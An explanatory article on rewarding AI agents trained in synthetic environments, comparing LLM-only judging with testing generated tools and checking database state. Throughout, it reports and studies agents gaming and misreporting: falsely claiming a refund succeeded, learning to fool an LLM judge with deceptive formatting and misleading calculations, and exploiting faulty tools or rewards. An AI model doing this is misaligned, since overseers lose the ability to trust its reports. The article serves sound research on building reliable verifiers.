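# Procedural tool testing and LLM-only judging in synthetic environments for training AI agents

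## Agents, tools, environments and rewards

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over several steps by calling tools, which are functions that read or change data, and reading the results. Developers increasingly train agents in synthetic environments, which are practice worlds, such as a made-up shop or job board, with data, tools and tasks that other language models have largely written. Each attempt must be scored on whether the agent did its task, because training makes the agent more likely to repeat whatever scores well. The method that takes the least work to set up is LLM-only judging, in which a second large language model (LLM) reads the record of the attempt and decides whether the agent succeeded. The main alternative starts with procedural tool testing, in which developers run each generated tool on prepared data before training begins and compare what it does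 with what it should do. Code can then inspect the environment's database after every attempt to decide whether the agent did the task.

### A shop and one task

A small invented shop can illustrate all the parts. Its database has an orders table and a refunds table. The tool `refund_order(order_id, amount)` should add a row to the refunds table and, if the amount equals the order's total, change the order's status from "paid" to "refunded". A second tool, `get_order(order_id)`, only reads the order. The agent's task is "refund order 17 in full".

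The state is the full contents of the database at one moment. The agent cannot see the state, and the task mentions no price, so a sensible agent first calls `get_order(17)` and finds that the total is 60.00. It then calls `refund_order(17, 60.00)`. The tool returns a confirmation, and the database changes as follows.

| | Initial state | Final state |
|---|---|---|
| orders, row 17 | total 60.00, status "paid" | total 60.00, status "refunded" |
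| orders, row 18 | total 25.00, status "paid" | total 25.00, status "paid" |
| refunds | empty | one row: order 17, amount 60.00 |

This change from one state to the next is a state transition. An agent that also refunded order 18 would have failed, because nobody asked for that refund. Once the refund is in the table, the agent writes a closing message, "refund issued", and stops. Its messages, its tool calls and the tool results together form the trajectory.

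### The shop as a decision process

Researchers describe this kind of setting as a partially observable Markov decision process. "Markov" means what happens next depends only on the current state and the action. "Partially observable" means the agent sees only part of the state. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) defines the process by seven components, six of which have a counterpart in the shop.

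| Part | Meaning | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| States $\mathcal{S}$ | every condition the environment can be in | every possible content of the two tables |
| Actions $\mathcal{A}$ | everything the agent can do | tool calls with their arguments, and messages |
| Transitions $\mathcal{P}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ | how likely each next state is, given the current state and action | the code of the tools, acting on the database |
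| Observations $\Omega$, with $\mathcal{O}(o_t \mid s_t, a_t)$ | what the agent can perceive, and how likely each observation is | tool results, such as the total of 60.00 |
| Reward $\mathcal{R}$ | a number for how well things went | the output of the verifier: 1 for a correct refund, otherwise 0 |

The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less, but it matters little when the only reward comes at the end. Because the agent cannot see the state, it bases each action on the history $h_t$, which is everything it has observed and done so far. The policy $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$ gives the probability of each possible next action. For an LLM agent, the policy is the model with its current parameters.

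Builders of synthetic environments divide them into the same parts. In the pipeline described in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the database defines the states, the tool interface defines actions, observations and transitions, and a separate module supplies the reward. *ScaleEnv* (Tu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) specifies that a tool call can change the database, but a message to the user changes only the conversation. Telling the user "refund issued" is therefore an action that leaves both tables unchanged.

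### Learning from groups of attempts

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts the task, a verifier gives the attempt a number (the reward), and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the actions in high-reward attempts more probable. Nobody has to show the model the right sequence of tool calls.

A reward means little without something to compare it with. A 1 on a task that the model always solves carries no news, while a 1 on a task that it nearly always fails is worth a great deal. Proximal policy optimization, an older algorithm, handles this by training a second model, typically about as large as the first, to predict how much reward to expect. Shao and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, a paper on mathematical reasoning, dropped the second model and took the baseline from the attempts themselves. Their method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO),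 samples a group of $G$ attempts at the same task and gives attempt $i$ the advantage

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward and std is the standard deviation. Attempts above the group's average become more probable and attempts below it less so. Two further terms in the objective act as brakes: one limits how much a single update can gain by shifting the model's probabilities, and the other penalises drift away from a reference copy of the model.

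Suppose the model attempts the refund eight times and succeeds twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all eight attempts succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero (implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero) and the model learns nothing from the task. If only one attempt succeeds, its advantage is about +2.65. GRPO therefore reinforces rare successes most strongly, which is useful on a difficult task if the reward is right but harmful if it is wrong. When the reward comes only at the end, GRPO also applies an attempt's advantage to every token, or word fragment, the agent wrote, so a false closing sentence in a rewarded attempt is reinforced as strongly as the tool calls before it.

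### Why language models write the environments

Comparing attempts in groups requires many attempts. In every training step, Wang and colleagues ran 16 attempts at each of 64 tasks, with 1,024 separate copies of their environments open at once. Few real services could support that many copies, and a real shop cannot reset order 17 to "paid" a thousand times so that an agent can try again. Many services also have no public programming interface, and the survey by Li and colleagues adds high costs, safety risks, private data and the difficulty of reproducing the same conditions.

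Benchmarks that people build by hand avoid these problems, but there are too few of them. τ²-bench, a common test of customer-service agents, covers three domains (airline, retail and telecom), and TheMCPCompany has five environments. According to *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*, an overview of the field, a typical benchmark has a few dozen to a few hundred tasks, which is enough to evaluate a model but far too few to train one. So developers now have language models write the environments as well. Song and colleagues (2026) generated 191 environments in *EnvScaler*, and Wang and colleagues generated 1,000 with Agent World Model.

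Such an environment can work in two ways. In a code-run environment, a language model writes the database and tools once, as a program, and ordinary code then executes every call. The shop is code-run. In a model-simulated environment, a language model instead makes up the result each time the agent calls a tool. *OccuBench* (2026), a test of agents on professional tasks, uses a model-simulated environment. The environment's state exists only implicitly, in the text in the simulating model's context window.

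Simulating tools with a language model saves much engineering work. In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, Li, Inan and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o4-mini a description of the tools, the expected reply format, one sample trajectory and the conversation so far, and had it answer the agent's tool calls. The same model then read the finished trajectory and assigned a reward of 1 or 0. In one of the paper's illustrations, the agent requests a customer profile that is not in the sample, and the simulator invents a plausible email address, street address and date of birth.

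This does no harm for a single lookup, but it causes problems when one result has to agree with another. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026), which also trains agents on simulated tools, warns that the same call in the same state may return different results in different attempts. That would undermine GRPO's comparison of attempts within a group, because they could differ in luck as well as quality. The paper's remedy is to list earlier calls and replies in the simulator's prompt so that it can give the same replies again.

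State transitions are harder to patch. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven large models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 400 tool calls from 167 code-run environments. The models received the full state before each call and the tool's source code, and had to predict the tool's reply and the changes to the stored data. When a call changed nothing, they got the resulting state right at least 97% of the time. With one change, their accuracy was between 36 and 72%, and with five changes no model got above 4%. For four of the seven models, on calls with three or more changes, 50 to 64% of the wrong states still came with a reply that matched the real one exactly. In the shop, such a simulator could answer "refund recorded" and two calls later give the status of order 17 as "paid".

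These figures probably overstate the damage to training somewhat. The scoring required an exact match, so a timestamp that no model could have guessed counted as an error. Some of the groups of calls were small, and the main tests ran the models without extended reasoning. But the models were also given the true state and the tool's code, which is more information than Li, Inan and colleagues' simulator had. Simulating the environment with a model also limits how developers can compute the reward. There is no database for code to inspect, so a language model becomes the judge almost by default, and developers have a real choice of verifier only when the tools run as code.

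### Verifiers and their errors

A verifier decides the reward. It can be code, a language model (called an LLM judge), or both. A state check is code that inspects the state after an attempt to decide whether the agent did the task. In the shop example, it would check that there is exactly one refund row, with order 17 and amount 60.00, that the status is "refunded", and that nothing else changed. One way to write such a check is to run a known correct solution, save the result as the ground-truth state, and compare each attempt's final state with it.

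A false positive is a failed attempt that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is a successful attempt that it rejects. Both happen even in mathematics, where the verifier only has to compare an answer with a reference. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that fixed rules rejected correct math answers written in unfamiliar formats, while language models that write out their verdict were easy to fool with empty characters or garbled text.

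In the shop, a judge can produce a false positive even when no text is garbled. Suppose the agent calls `refund_order(17, 600.00)`, the tool returns an error because the amount exceeds the total, and the agent writes "refund issued" anyway. The tables have not changed, but the closing message reads as it would after a successful attempt. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) describes an airline agent that announces a 686-dollar refund that does not appear in the database. On AppWorld, a suite of personal-app tasks with database checks, such false claims made up 75.8% of failures among agent designs that explicitly signal completion. Advani worries that judges infer success from these same claims.

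How serious this is depends on what the judge reads. *MCAIR* (2026) separately judges whether the trajectory supports the claim that the agent completed the task and whether the final report makes that claim. It calls the agent unfaithful when the report makes the claim but the trajectory doesn't support it. A judge that reads the whole trajectory can compare it with the report. The judge in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) could generally do this. For instance, it caught an agent that wrote in an email that a handbook was attached when the tool call contained no attachment. A careful judge should likewise notice an error message after `refund_order(17, 600.00)`.

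Tools that fail without an error message are a harder case. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) reports that, after a tool failed, agents asserted a value they did not have, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10 to 25% of cases depending on the prompt. The most important factor was whether the tool's response explicitly indicated the failure. When it did, the agents reported the failure honestly. If `refund_order` returns "ok" without saving anything, the failure shows only in the database, so neither the agent nor a judge that reads only the trajectory can detect it.

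Tools written by a language model can easily contain faults like this one, which make a correct agent fail. Suppose the tool saves the refund when the amount is passed as 60.00 but not when it is passed as 60, and returns "ok" both times. An agent that passes 60 has made a good call, but the state check gives it 0. The check is right about the database, but the result affects training as a false negative would, because GRPO makes a good call less probable. If the tool instead required the amount to be less than the total, rather than at most the total, it would block every full refund. All eight attempts at a full refund would then earn 0, and each would get an advantage of 0. If one of those agents claimed success anyway and an LLM judge accepted the claim, that attempt alone would get the advantage of +2.65.

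An agent is reward hacking when it repeatedly gains reward through a flaw in the verifier instead of by doing the task. It need not intend to. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent in a boat-racing game that earned points for hitting targets along the course. The agent learned to circle in a lagoon, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared, and scored on average 20% more than human players without finishing the race. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains that such habits persist because training strengthens whatever scores well, so a cheat that succeeds during training becomes more likely afterwards.

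Developers take three approaches to assigning rewards. Some rely on an LLM judge, which needs no separate checking code for each task and can assess what the agent told the user as well as what it did. Others, including Tu and colleagues, want to replace the judge with tested tools and state checks. Wang and colleagues use a code-augmented judge, an LLM that receives the results of state checks along with the trajectory. Developers disagree about whether agents learn to exploit a judge's errors during training, which setup produces agents that do better on tasks they have not practised, and how trustworthy the tests and checks are when language models write those too.

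## The case for letting a language model judge the agent

To set up an LLM judge, a developer writes a prompt that contains the task, a record of the attempt and instructions for assessing it. The record can be the whole trajectory or only the agent's final answer. Some prompts add a reference answer, or a rubric, which is a list of what a good attempt must and must not do. The judge replies in text, and a few lines of code convert the reply to a number. The code maps "correct" to 1 and "incorrect" to 0, or calculates the share of rubric items that the attempt meets. This number is the reward $r_i$ in GRPO's formula, and training otherwise runs as it would with any other verifier.

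A rubric's finer scale can help when a task is hard. Even if all eight attempts at the refund fail, a judge with a rubric can give more credit to one in which the agent looked up the order's total, so the model still learns something.

Developers also decide how much the judge sees. Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, trained models on mathematical problems and showed the judge only the question and the text inside the answer tags, so that persuasive commentary elsewhere could not sway it. An agent's work is harder to trim because much of the evidence is in the tool calls. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), which covers agents that operate graphical interfaces, describes two methods. SmartSnap trains the agent to collect snapshots that prove it did the task, and a small judge reads those instead of a long, cluttered trajectory.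 ZeroGUI shows a judge the same screenshots several times and accepts the attempt only if every answer is yes. This removes false positives that vary between queries, but not those the judge repeats every time.

### Why developers want a judge

Many tasks don't change a database. Suppose a customer of the shop asks whether to return a jacket or have it repaired. A good attempt ends in advice and leaves both tables unchanged. A state check can confirm that nothing changed, but it would also pass an attempt that ends in bad advice or a rude reply. Even in the refund task, the agent should tell the customer how much money is coming back, which a check of the tables can't confirm. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, lists criteria its judges apply to an agent's work, including helpfulness, relevance, the right amount of detail and the appearance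 of whatever the agent has made. It would be hard to write code that measures any of these.

A judge can also accept a correct solution that nobody foresaw. If the task is "make up for the late delivery of order 17", an agent might reasonably refund part of the price, issue a voucher or send a replacement. A state check written for only one of these solutions would reject the other two. Simonds and colleagues met a simple version of this problem. Their program could check only integrals written in the syntax of SymPy, a mathematics library. Their untrained model often got the syntax wrong, so its first score was low, although it solved 54% of the problems when formatting errors were set aside. The LLM judge was less sensitive to these errors.

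A judge can also give credit for a good call when the tool is broken. The faulty `refund_order` answers "ok" to an amount of 60 but saves nothing, so a state check gives the agent 0. A judge that reads the trajectory gives 1, because the agent made the right call and received a confirmation. If the tool instead blocks every full refund with an error message, the judge can reward an agent that reports the problem honestly over one that claims success, while a check of the refunds table scores both 0. However, the judge will sometimes reward a refund that never happened. One can argue that this is acceptable because training is supposed to improve the agent's decisions, and the decision was right. That argument works only when the tool is at fault, which the judge has to infer from the tool's description and replies.

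Simonds and colleagues mainly argue that designing reward functions and monitoring them for reward hacking takes so much labour that reinforcement learning is confined to areas where an organisation can justify the engineering. In their example, a person can easily see whether an M4 bolt meets its specification, but would need a great deal of time to write code for all the design rules. With a model as judge, agents could train in the browsers and applications that people already use, without anyone building a special version with a reward function inside. The argument relies on the generator-verifier gap, the idea that checking a solution is often easier than finding one. If so, a model could usefully judge work that it could not do itself.

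### Rubrics taken from observed attempts

If a judge is only asked to score a trajectory, it has to decide for itself what matters, and *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* argues that such scores can be subjective. The system it describes, SynthAgent, instead gives the judge a checklist for each task. SynthAgent also uses language models to simulate both the tools and the user.

To build a task, SynthAgent gives a large teacher model, Qwen3-235B, a description of a person, such as an engineer repairing a database. The teacher writes a workflow that this person might follow, a set of tools (about four per task) and a list of forbidden behaviours, such as restarting the production database at peak hours. It then rewrites the task as a vague request and moves the details into a note that only the simulated user can see, so the agent has to ask for them.

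The teacher wrote the workflow before anyone had tried the task, and it might contain steps that the tools do not support. So SynthAgent bases the rubric on what the teacher does in four attempts at the task in the simulated environment. A language model compares each trajectory with the workflow and extracts the subgoals that the teacher reached and the questions that it asked the user. If too many steps of the workflow remain undone, SynthAgent discards the task. The rubric therefore describes things that at least one agent has done, although a step counts as done if a simulated tool replied as if it had worked.

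One of the published tasks is to make a weekly newsletter for an elderly person. Its rubric has seven subgoals, such as transcribing a voice message and finding a suitable quotation, and five things to settle with the user, such as the tone and the intended readers. It also forbids the agent to transcribe a recording without first confirming that it lasts at most 90 seconds. A smaller model, Qwen3-30B, reads the trajectory $\tau$ alongside the rubric, and the reward is

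$$R(\tau) = I(\tau) \cdot \frac{N_{\text{subgoals}}(\tau) + I_{\text{user}}(\tau)}{2}$$

where $N_{\text{subgoals}}$ is the fraction of subgoals completed, $I_{\text{user}}$ is the fraction of required exchanges with the user that took place, and $I$ is 0 if the agent did anything forbidden and 1 otherwise. (The printed equation lacks the division by 2, which the text then adds. It makes no practical difference, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation anyway.) An agent that reaches six of the seven subgoals and settles four of the five questions earns about 0.83. If it transcribed the recording without asking how long it was, it earns 0, however good the newsletter.

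*Mock Worlds, Real Skills* used this method to train Qwen3-8B on about 15,000 tool tasks and 4,000 mathematics and search problems. Generating the tools, task and rubric took about 25,000 tokens per task, all from models the researchers ran themselves. The table compares the trained model's scores on τ²-bench, in percent, with those of three other models.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Airline | Telecom | Retail |
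|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 15.0 | 8.8 | 32.5 |
| Mathematics and search only | 22.0 | 26.1 | 38.2 |
| With tool tasks, but no hidden details | 22.0 | 28.9 | 35.3 |
| Full SynthAgent | 34.5 | 38.2 | 57.2 |

These results are the best support for LLM-only judging among the designs described here, because τ²-bench compares the final state of a real database with the correct one. Training used no state checks on the tool tasks, yet the model became much better at passing such checks, despite any errors the judge made. Reinforcement learning also beat imitation. The same model scored only 28.0, 32.2 and 43.0 when trained to copy about 15,000 of the teacher's trajectories.

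It is less clear how much the rubrics contributed, because no run used a judge without a rubric and none used a state check. The third row also suggests that much of the gain came from the vague requests, since tool tasks without hidden details added almost nothing. The researchers report that the judge's scores became more consistent during training. They scored the same trajectories six times, and the variance fell from 1.8 for the untrained model to 1.1 after 192 steps. Lower variance doesn't show that the scores were accurate, since a judge that gave every attempt full marks would have a variance of zero.

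### Simulated tools with a second model to audit them

If the tools are simulated too, the judge's verdict is only as reliable as the replies it reads. *SynthTools* (Castellani, Ye and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by using a second language model to audit the simulator. The simulator first checks a call's arguments against the tool's specification and returns an error if, say, a price is negative. If the call is valid, the simulator writes a reply that should agree with a text listing the facts of the task, such as customers, orders and stock. The auditing model then reads the specification, the call and the reply, decides whether the reply is correct, and explains why. Developers can use the audit to discard tools that the simulator handles badly, or to have the simulator redo a reply while the agent is attempting a task.

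Castellani and colleagues tested the audit on 698 cases. They constructed 200 of these to probe the audit and checked its verdicts on them by hand. A program could grade the other 498. They report 99% accuracy and no false positives, meaning that the audit never passed a wrong reply. Their counts do not quite agree, because they give 680 correct verdicts, which would be 97%, but mention only nine errors, which would be 99%. The simulator had answered about 98% of the 498 program-graded calls correctly, so those cases included only about ten wrong replies for the audit to catch.

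In a larger run, the audit accepted 94% of 3,324 simulated replies. But the errors were spread across many tools, and 43% of the 352 tools gave at least one wrong reply in eight to ten test calls. An agent that makes 20 calls in one attempt could easily get a few wrong replies.

The audit's accuracy is weak evidence of how well a model can judge an agent. Comparing one reply with a written specification is a short, closed task, but judging a trajectory means following many calls and working out whether together they achieved what the user wanted. Castellani and colleagues also did not train an agent with their tools. The audit could also miss the fault that Liu and colleagues found in simulators, which often gave exactly the right reply but got the resulting state wrong.

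### What Moonshot does with its judges

Moonshot has used simulated tools and rubric judging on a far larger scale. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), it collected the specifications of more than 3,000 real tools and used language models to generate over 20,000 more. It then generated thousands of agents with different sets of tools, along with tasks for them. Each task had a rubric that stated the criteria for success, the expected pattern of tool use and checkpoints. Language models simulated the users and the tools. The tool simulator updated a state after each call and was designed to produce occasional partial failures.

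An LLM judge compared every trajectory with its rubric, and Moonshot kept only those that passed. It used them for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. Filtering is a safer use of a judge than setting rewards, because each mistaken pass adds one bad example to the training data. In reinforcement learning, rewarding a bad attempt makes the model produce more like it, and the judge may mistakenly reward some of those too. For coding tasks, where authenticity mattered most, Moonshot ran real code and used test suite results.

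In K2's reinforcement learning, Moonshot based rewards on the answers to tasks where these could be checked. For creative writing and other subjective tasks, K2 acted as its own critic, comparing pairs of its responses against rubrics, some of which Moonshot had written to prevent reward hacking. Moonshot kept retraining the critic on attempts at the checkable tasks, hoping that better judgement there would carry over to the subjective ones. For tasks with detailed instructions, code checked requirements such as length, a judge assessed those that needed interpretation, and Moonshot added a check for responses that falsely claimed to have complied.

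K2.5 followed in early 2026 with a similar split between fixed rules and judges. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* states that fixed rules decide the reward for agentic tasks with verifiable solutions. Judges add finer scores "on top of verified reward signals" for coding agents, search agents and others, and Moonshot uses several rubrics so that the model cannot exploit the quirks of a single one. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes training agents in sandboxes that keep their state over attempts of up to a million tokens. Moonshot's practice supports the claim that judges are needed for qualities that code misses, but it gives much less support to relying on a judge alone when code could check the result.

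### Whether stronger judges solve the problem

The obvious worry is that the model will learn to fool the judge. The most hopeful reply is that judges get harder to fool as they improve, and the evidence usually cited for this comes from Simonds and colleagues. They began with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 2, 3, 7 and a target of 19, one solution is (7 × 3) − 2. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, produced the answers, and a fixed copy of it judged them. A program also checked every answer, but only to measure the judge's errors.

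The researchers tried four judging prompts, from simple to very explicit. At first the judge rejected nearly all wrong answers under every prompt. As training went on, the model learned to fool the judge under three of the four prompts, using deceptive formatting and misleading calculations. The model's true performance suffered, but the judge kept rewarding it. The model did not learn to fool the judge under the most explicit prompt, and it improved by about 20%, as much as a model trained on the program's verdicts.

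In another experiment, on integration problems, GPT-4o replaced the previous judge. The model in training was now a version of Qwen 2.5 7B that had learned from the reasoning of DeepSeek's models. Training raised its score on problems from the MIT Integration Bee, a student competition, from 50% to 67%. GPT-4o scored only 42%, so a judge can apparently improve a model that is already better than it at the task. Simonds and colleagues write that GPT-4o resisted manipulation and was much less sensitive to the wording of its prompt. They suggest that judges may become reliable faster than models learn to exploit them, at least in formal reasoning, though they call this an open question. If they are right, there is reason for optimism, since today's best models are far stronger than GPT-4o.

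Their experiments cannot show that the judge's strength made the difference, because the documented manipulation happened on Countdown with the small judge, while the run with GPT-4o used a different kind of problem and trained a different model. They give no error rates for GPT-4o, and they stopped that run because of its cost while the scores were still rising. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4o and other judges could accept an empty opening such as "Solution" as a correct answer. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found that stronger judges did not close the gap between approval and correctness on school mathematics, although the transfer tests only went up to models with 14 billion parameters.

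Unlike a judge of mathematics, a judge of agents can also lack information it needs. Everything needed to check a Countdown answer is in the question and the answer, so a stronger judge can always do better. But whether order 17 was refunded depends on the database, which a judge cannot see however well it reads the trajectory. To show that strength protects judges of agents, researchers would have to train the same model on the same tool tasks under a weak judge and a strong one, and compare both judges' verdicts with state checks that neither could see. The strong judge's false positives would have to stay rare long after the model had stopped improving, including on tasks where tools fail silently and when the model in training is as capable as the judge.

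## The case for testing every tool before training

If a refund tool returns "ok" without saving the refund, an LLM judge rewards the agent for a refund that never happened, while a state check penalises it for a correct call. Developers who test their tools before training conclude that no verifier can make up for a broken tool, because verifiers score the results of the agent's actions and the tools determine those results.

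Such faults don't average out over thousands of attempts, because a generated tool is a fixed program that normally fails in the same way whenever it receives the same call on the same data. The refund tool, for example, saves an amount passed as 60.00 but drops one passed as 60. If four of eight attempts use each form, the rewards under a state check have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Every attempt with 60.00 then gets an advantage of +1, and every attempt with 60 gets −1. GRPO therefore teaches the model a rule about decimal places that may hold only in this shop.

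Tu and colleagues make the fullest case for testing. They argue that an environment should be built on code that someone has run and verified, and they report that a model learned less when they built tasks without executing the tools.

Developers can test every tool and still prepare agents for the faults of real services, by adding outages on purpose to tools that otherwise work. *EnvScaler* lists the lack of network delays and realistic patterns of error in its own environments as a limitation. An agent can learn to try again after an outage, and that habit is useful everywhere. But if a wrong rule means a shop can never refund an order in full, the agent can only learn not to offer full refunds.

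### How ScaleEnv builds and tests a tool

The ScaleEnv pipeline starts from the name of a domain, such as "job seeking". A language model first writes a tool schema, which lists each tool's purpose and parameters, what must be true before a call and what will be true afterwards. In the job-seeking domain, the user must upload a résumé before the agent can submit an application. For the invented shop, the schema would state that `refund_order` needs an existing order and an amount no greater than the order's total. After the call, the refunds table would have one more row, and the order's status would be "refunded" if the amount equals the total. The schema also names the errors that a tool should raise when a call doesn't meet the conditions required beforehand.

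A database agent then works backwards from the tools to the tables they need. If a tool submits job applications, there must be a table of applications and a table of jobs for them to refer to. The agent merges duplicate tables, records which tables each tool uses, and sets integrity constraints, which are rules the data must always obey. In the shop, for example, every refund would have to belong to an existing order. The database schema that Tu and colleagues show for job seeking has five tables, covering applications, notes, stages, interviews and feedback.

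The pipeline tests the database before any tool exists. A model turns the schema into code and writes scripts that check the constraints. When a script fails, a debugging agent reads the error message, changes the code and runs the script again until all the scripts pass. Testing the database first makes later tool failures easier to interpret, since a correct tool can still fail on a faulty database.

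Next, a code agent writes each tool while a test agent writes unit tests for it. A unit test is a single call with a known correct result. The test agent also prepares a small database for each test, because testing a full refund, for example, requires a paid order. Since the two agents work in parallel, the expected results should come from the schema rather than from the finished code.

### One bug and its repair

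A test can end in three ways. It is a success if the call finishes without an error and produces exactly the expected state transition. It is an anticipated rejection if the tool refuses a bad input with an error that the schema prescribes. Everything else is an unexpected failure, including a call that finishes normally but leaves the wrong data behind.

Suppose the code agent writes this version of the refund tool.

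```python
def refund_order(order_id, amount):
    if order_id not in orders:
        raise KeyError("no such order")
    order = orders[order_id]
    if amount >= order.total:
        raise ValueError("amount exceeds the total")
    refunds.append((order_id, amount))
    if amount == order.total:
        order.status = "refunded"
    return "refund recorded"
```

The test agent prepares a database in which order 17 has a total of 60.00 and the status "paid", and the refunds table is empty. It resets this database before each of three tests.

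| Call | Expected result | Actual result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| `refund_order(17, 20.00)` | one refund row, status still "paid" | as expected | success |
| `refund_order(17, 600.00)` | error "amount exceeds the total", no change to the tables | as expected | anticipated rejection |
| `refund_order(17, 60.00)` | one refund row, status "refunded" | error "amount exceeds the total" | unexpected failure |

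The calls with 600.00 and 60.00 return the same error, which is correct for 600.00 but wrong for 60.00. The test therefore needs an expected result for each call. Treating every error as a fault would reject the tool for correctly refusing 600.00, while accepting any well-formed error message would miss the bug with 60.00.

The pipeline sends the failed test and its error log to the debugging agent. The agent should change `>=` to `>` in the fifth line of the function, because 60.00 does not exceed 60.00. On a second run, the full refund adds its row and changes the status, and the tool still refuses 600.00.

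Comparing states also exposes faults that raise no error. If the code agent had left out the line that appends to `refunds`, the tool would still return "refund recorded", but the test would show that the table was empty.

The debugging agent may repair the prepared database instead of the tool, because test agents also make mistakes. If the test agent had given order 17 a total of 50.00, a correct tool would reject a refund of 60.00. But the debugging agent could also use this option to hide a bug by changing the data. With the faulty `>=`, it could raise the order's total to 61.00, and the call would go through. The status would stay "paid", so the test would still fail unless the expected state was also changed. Checking for an exact expected state therefore limits the damage a careless repair can do, but it doesn't help if the code agent and the test agent misread the schema in the same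 way.

Tu and colleagues built 16 domains like this, most with several dozen tools, using models such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 as the various agents. Building the schemas and code took about 546,000 tokens per domain. This was less than 4% of all the tokens used, because each of the 2,560 tasks took another 93,000. A ScaleEnv task still takes almost four times as many tokens to create as a SynthAgent task, which takes 25,000. ScaleEnv makes up some of the difference during training, when its tools cost almost nothing to run.

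### EnvScaler's hundred calls

*EnvScaler*, which appeared in January 2026, a month before ScaleEnv, tests a whole environment at once, without writing down expected results in advance. Each environment is a Python program, averaging about 19 tools. A testing agent receives the tool descriptions and the current state but not the code, so it cannot tailor its calls to the cases that the programmer remembered to handle. In each round it makes one call, which can be valid or deliberately bad, such as a request to delete a file that doesn't exist. It is instructed to spread its calls over all the tools and to try wrong types, empty values and extreme values.

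The program executes the call. A checking agent then reads the tool's source code, the result, and the state before and after the call, and gives a verdict of "pass", "warning" or "fail". A warning means the tool works but has a weakness, such as a missing input check. The testing agent receives the verdict and chooses its next call.

Changes to the data persist between rounds, so the fortieth call runs on a database that earlier calls have altered. This can reveal faults that would not appear on a fresh database. Even after its repair, the refund tool above never checks for earlier refunds, so it would refund order 17 twice. None of the three tests in the table would find this fault, because each starts with an empty refunds table.

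The environment's score is the average verdict over $N$ rounds:

$$\text{score}_{\text{env}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\text{judge}_j$$

Here $\text{judge}_j$ is 1 if call $j$ passes and 0 if it fails. The formula doesn't specify how much a warning counts. *EnvScaler* sets $N$ to 100 and discards environments that score below 0.85, which left 191 of 266. The failed calls most often involved type or attribute errors, which occur when, for example, code treats a number as text or tries to read a field that doesn't exist. Inconsistent handling of the state was the next most common problem.

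With GPT-4.1-mini, the hundred rounds used about 1.8 million tokens and cost 77 cents per environment, three quarters of the environment's total cost. At that rate, testing all 266 environments would have cost about 200 dollars, so few developers would skip the tests to save money.

### What a hundred calls can miss

If the checking agent never makes a mistake and the calls are independent, a fault that 2% of calls trigger goes undetected in all hundred rounds with probability $0.98^{100}$, or about 13%. For a fault that 1% of calls trigger, the probability is 37%. Even finding the fault may not help, because a 2% fault lowers the score by only about two points and the environment still passes. The threshold can remove only environments that are bad overall, and some of those may still pass by chance.

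| Calls the environment handles correctly | Chance of scoring at least 0.85 |
|---|---|
| 70% | under 0.1% |
| 80% | 13% |
| 85% | 57% |
| 90% | 96% |

(The paper describes the rule in two ways. If a score must be above 0.85, and not merely reach it, the 13% falls to 8%.)

An environment that mishandles one call in ten will therefore almost certainly pass. An agent that made 15 calls in it and met faults at the same rate would avoid them all only about 21% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, because the testing agent tries to trigger faults with inputs that a sensible agent would rarely send.

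The average also doesn't show how the faults are distributed among the tools. A hundred rounds over 19 tools gives each tool about five calls, so a tool that fails on one call in five has roughly a one-in-three chance of passing all of them. If two tools never worked and the other 17 always did, the environment would still score about 0.89. That might be harmless if the two tools were rarely used, but in the shop one of them could be `refund_order`, which most of the tasks need.

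Training will then expose faults that the tests missed, because it makes far more calls. In its reinforcement learning, *EnvScaler* ran eight attempts at each of 64 tasks per training step, spread over 51 environments. Attempts averaged about 15 steps in a trial run, which implies roughly 150 calls per environment in every training step. If a fault that affects 2% of the tester's calls is equally common among the agent's, agents will trigger it about three times per training step, and training ran for up to 200 of these steps.

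### A judge that the policy cannot reach

The checking agent is itself an LLM judge and can be wrong. *EnvScaler* therefore still relies on a model's judgement, but before training instead of during it.

Testing the tools before training matters because the policy never receives a reward from the checking agent, so GRPO cannot amplify the agent's errors. The agent gives its verdicts once, on calls that another model chose, and nothing steers those calls towards cases it misjudges. Developers can also review a sample of the verdicts before starting a training run.

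The checking agent also has better evidence than a judge that reads trajectories, because it can check whether the refund is in the table. Its job is easier than that of the simulators Liu and colleagues tested, which had to predict how a call would change the data, because it only has to assess a change that ordinary code has already made.

Keeping the judge out of the policy's reach prevents the policy from exploiting the judge, but not the tools. If the judge passes a broken tool, the fault becomes part of the environment, and the policy will have many thousands of calls in which to discover it. For example, if a tool marks an order as refunded even when the amount is zero, and the task's state check looks only at the order's status, an agent could earn a reward without refunding any money.

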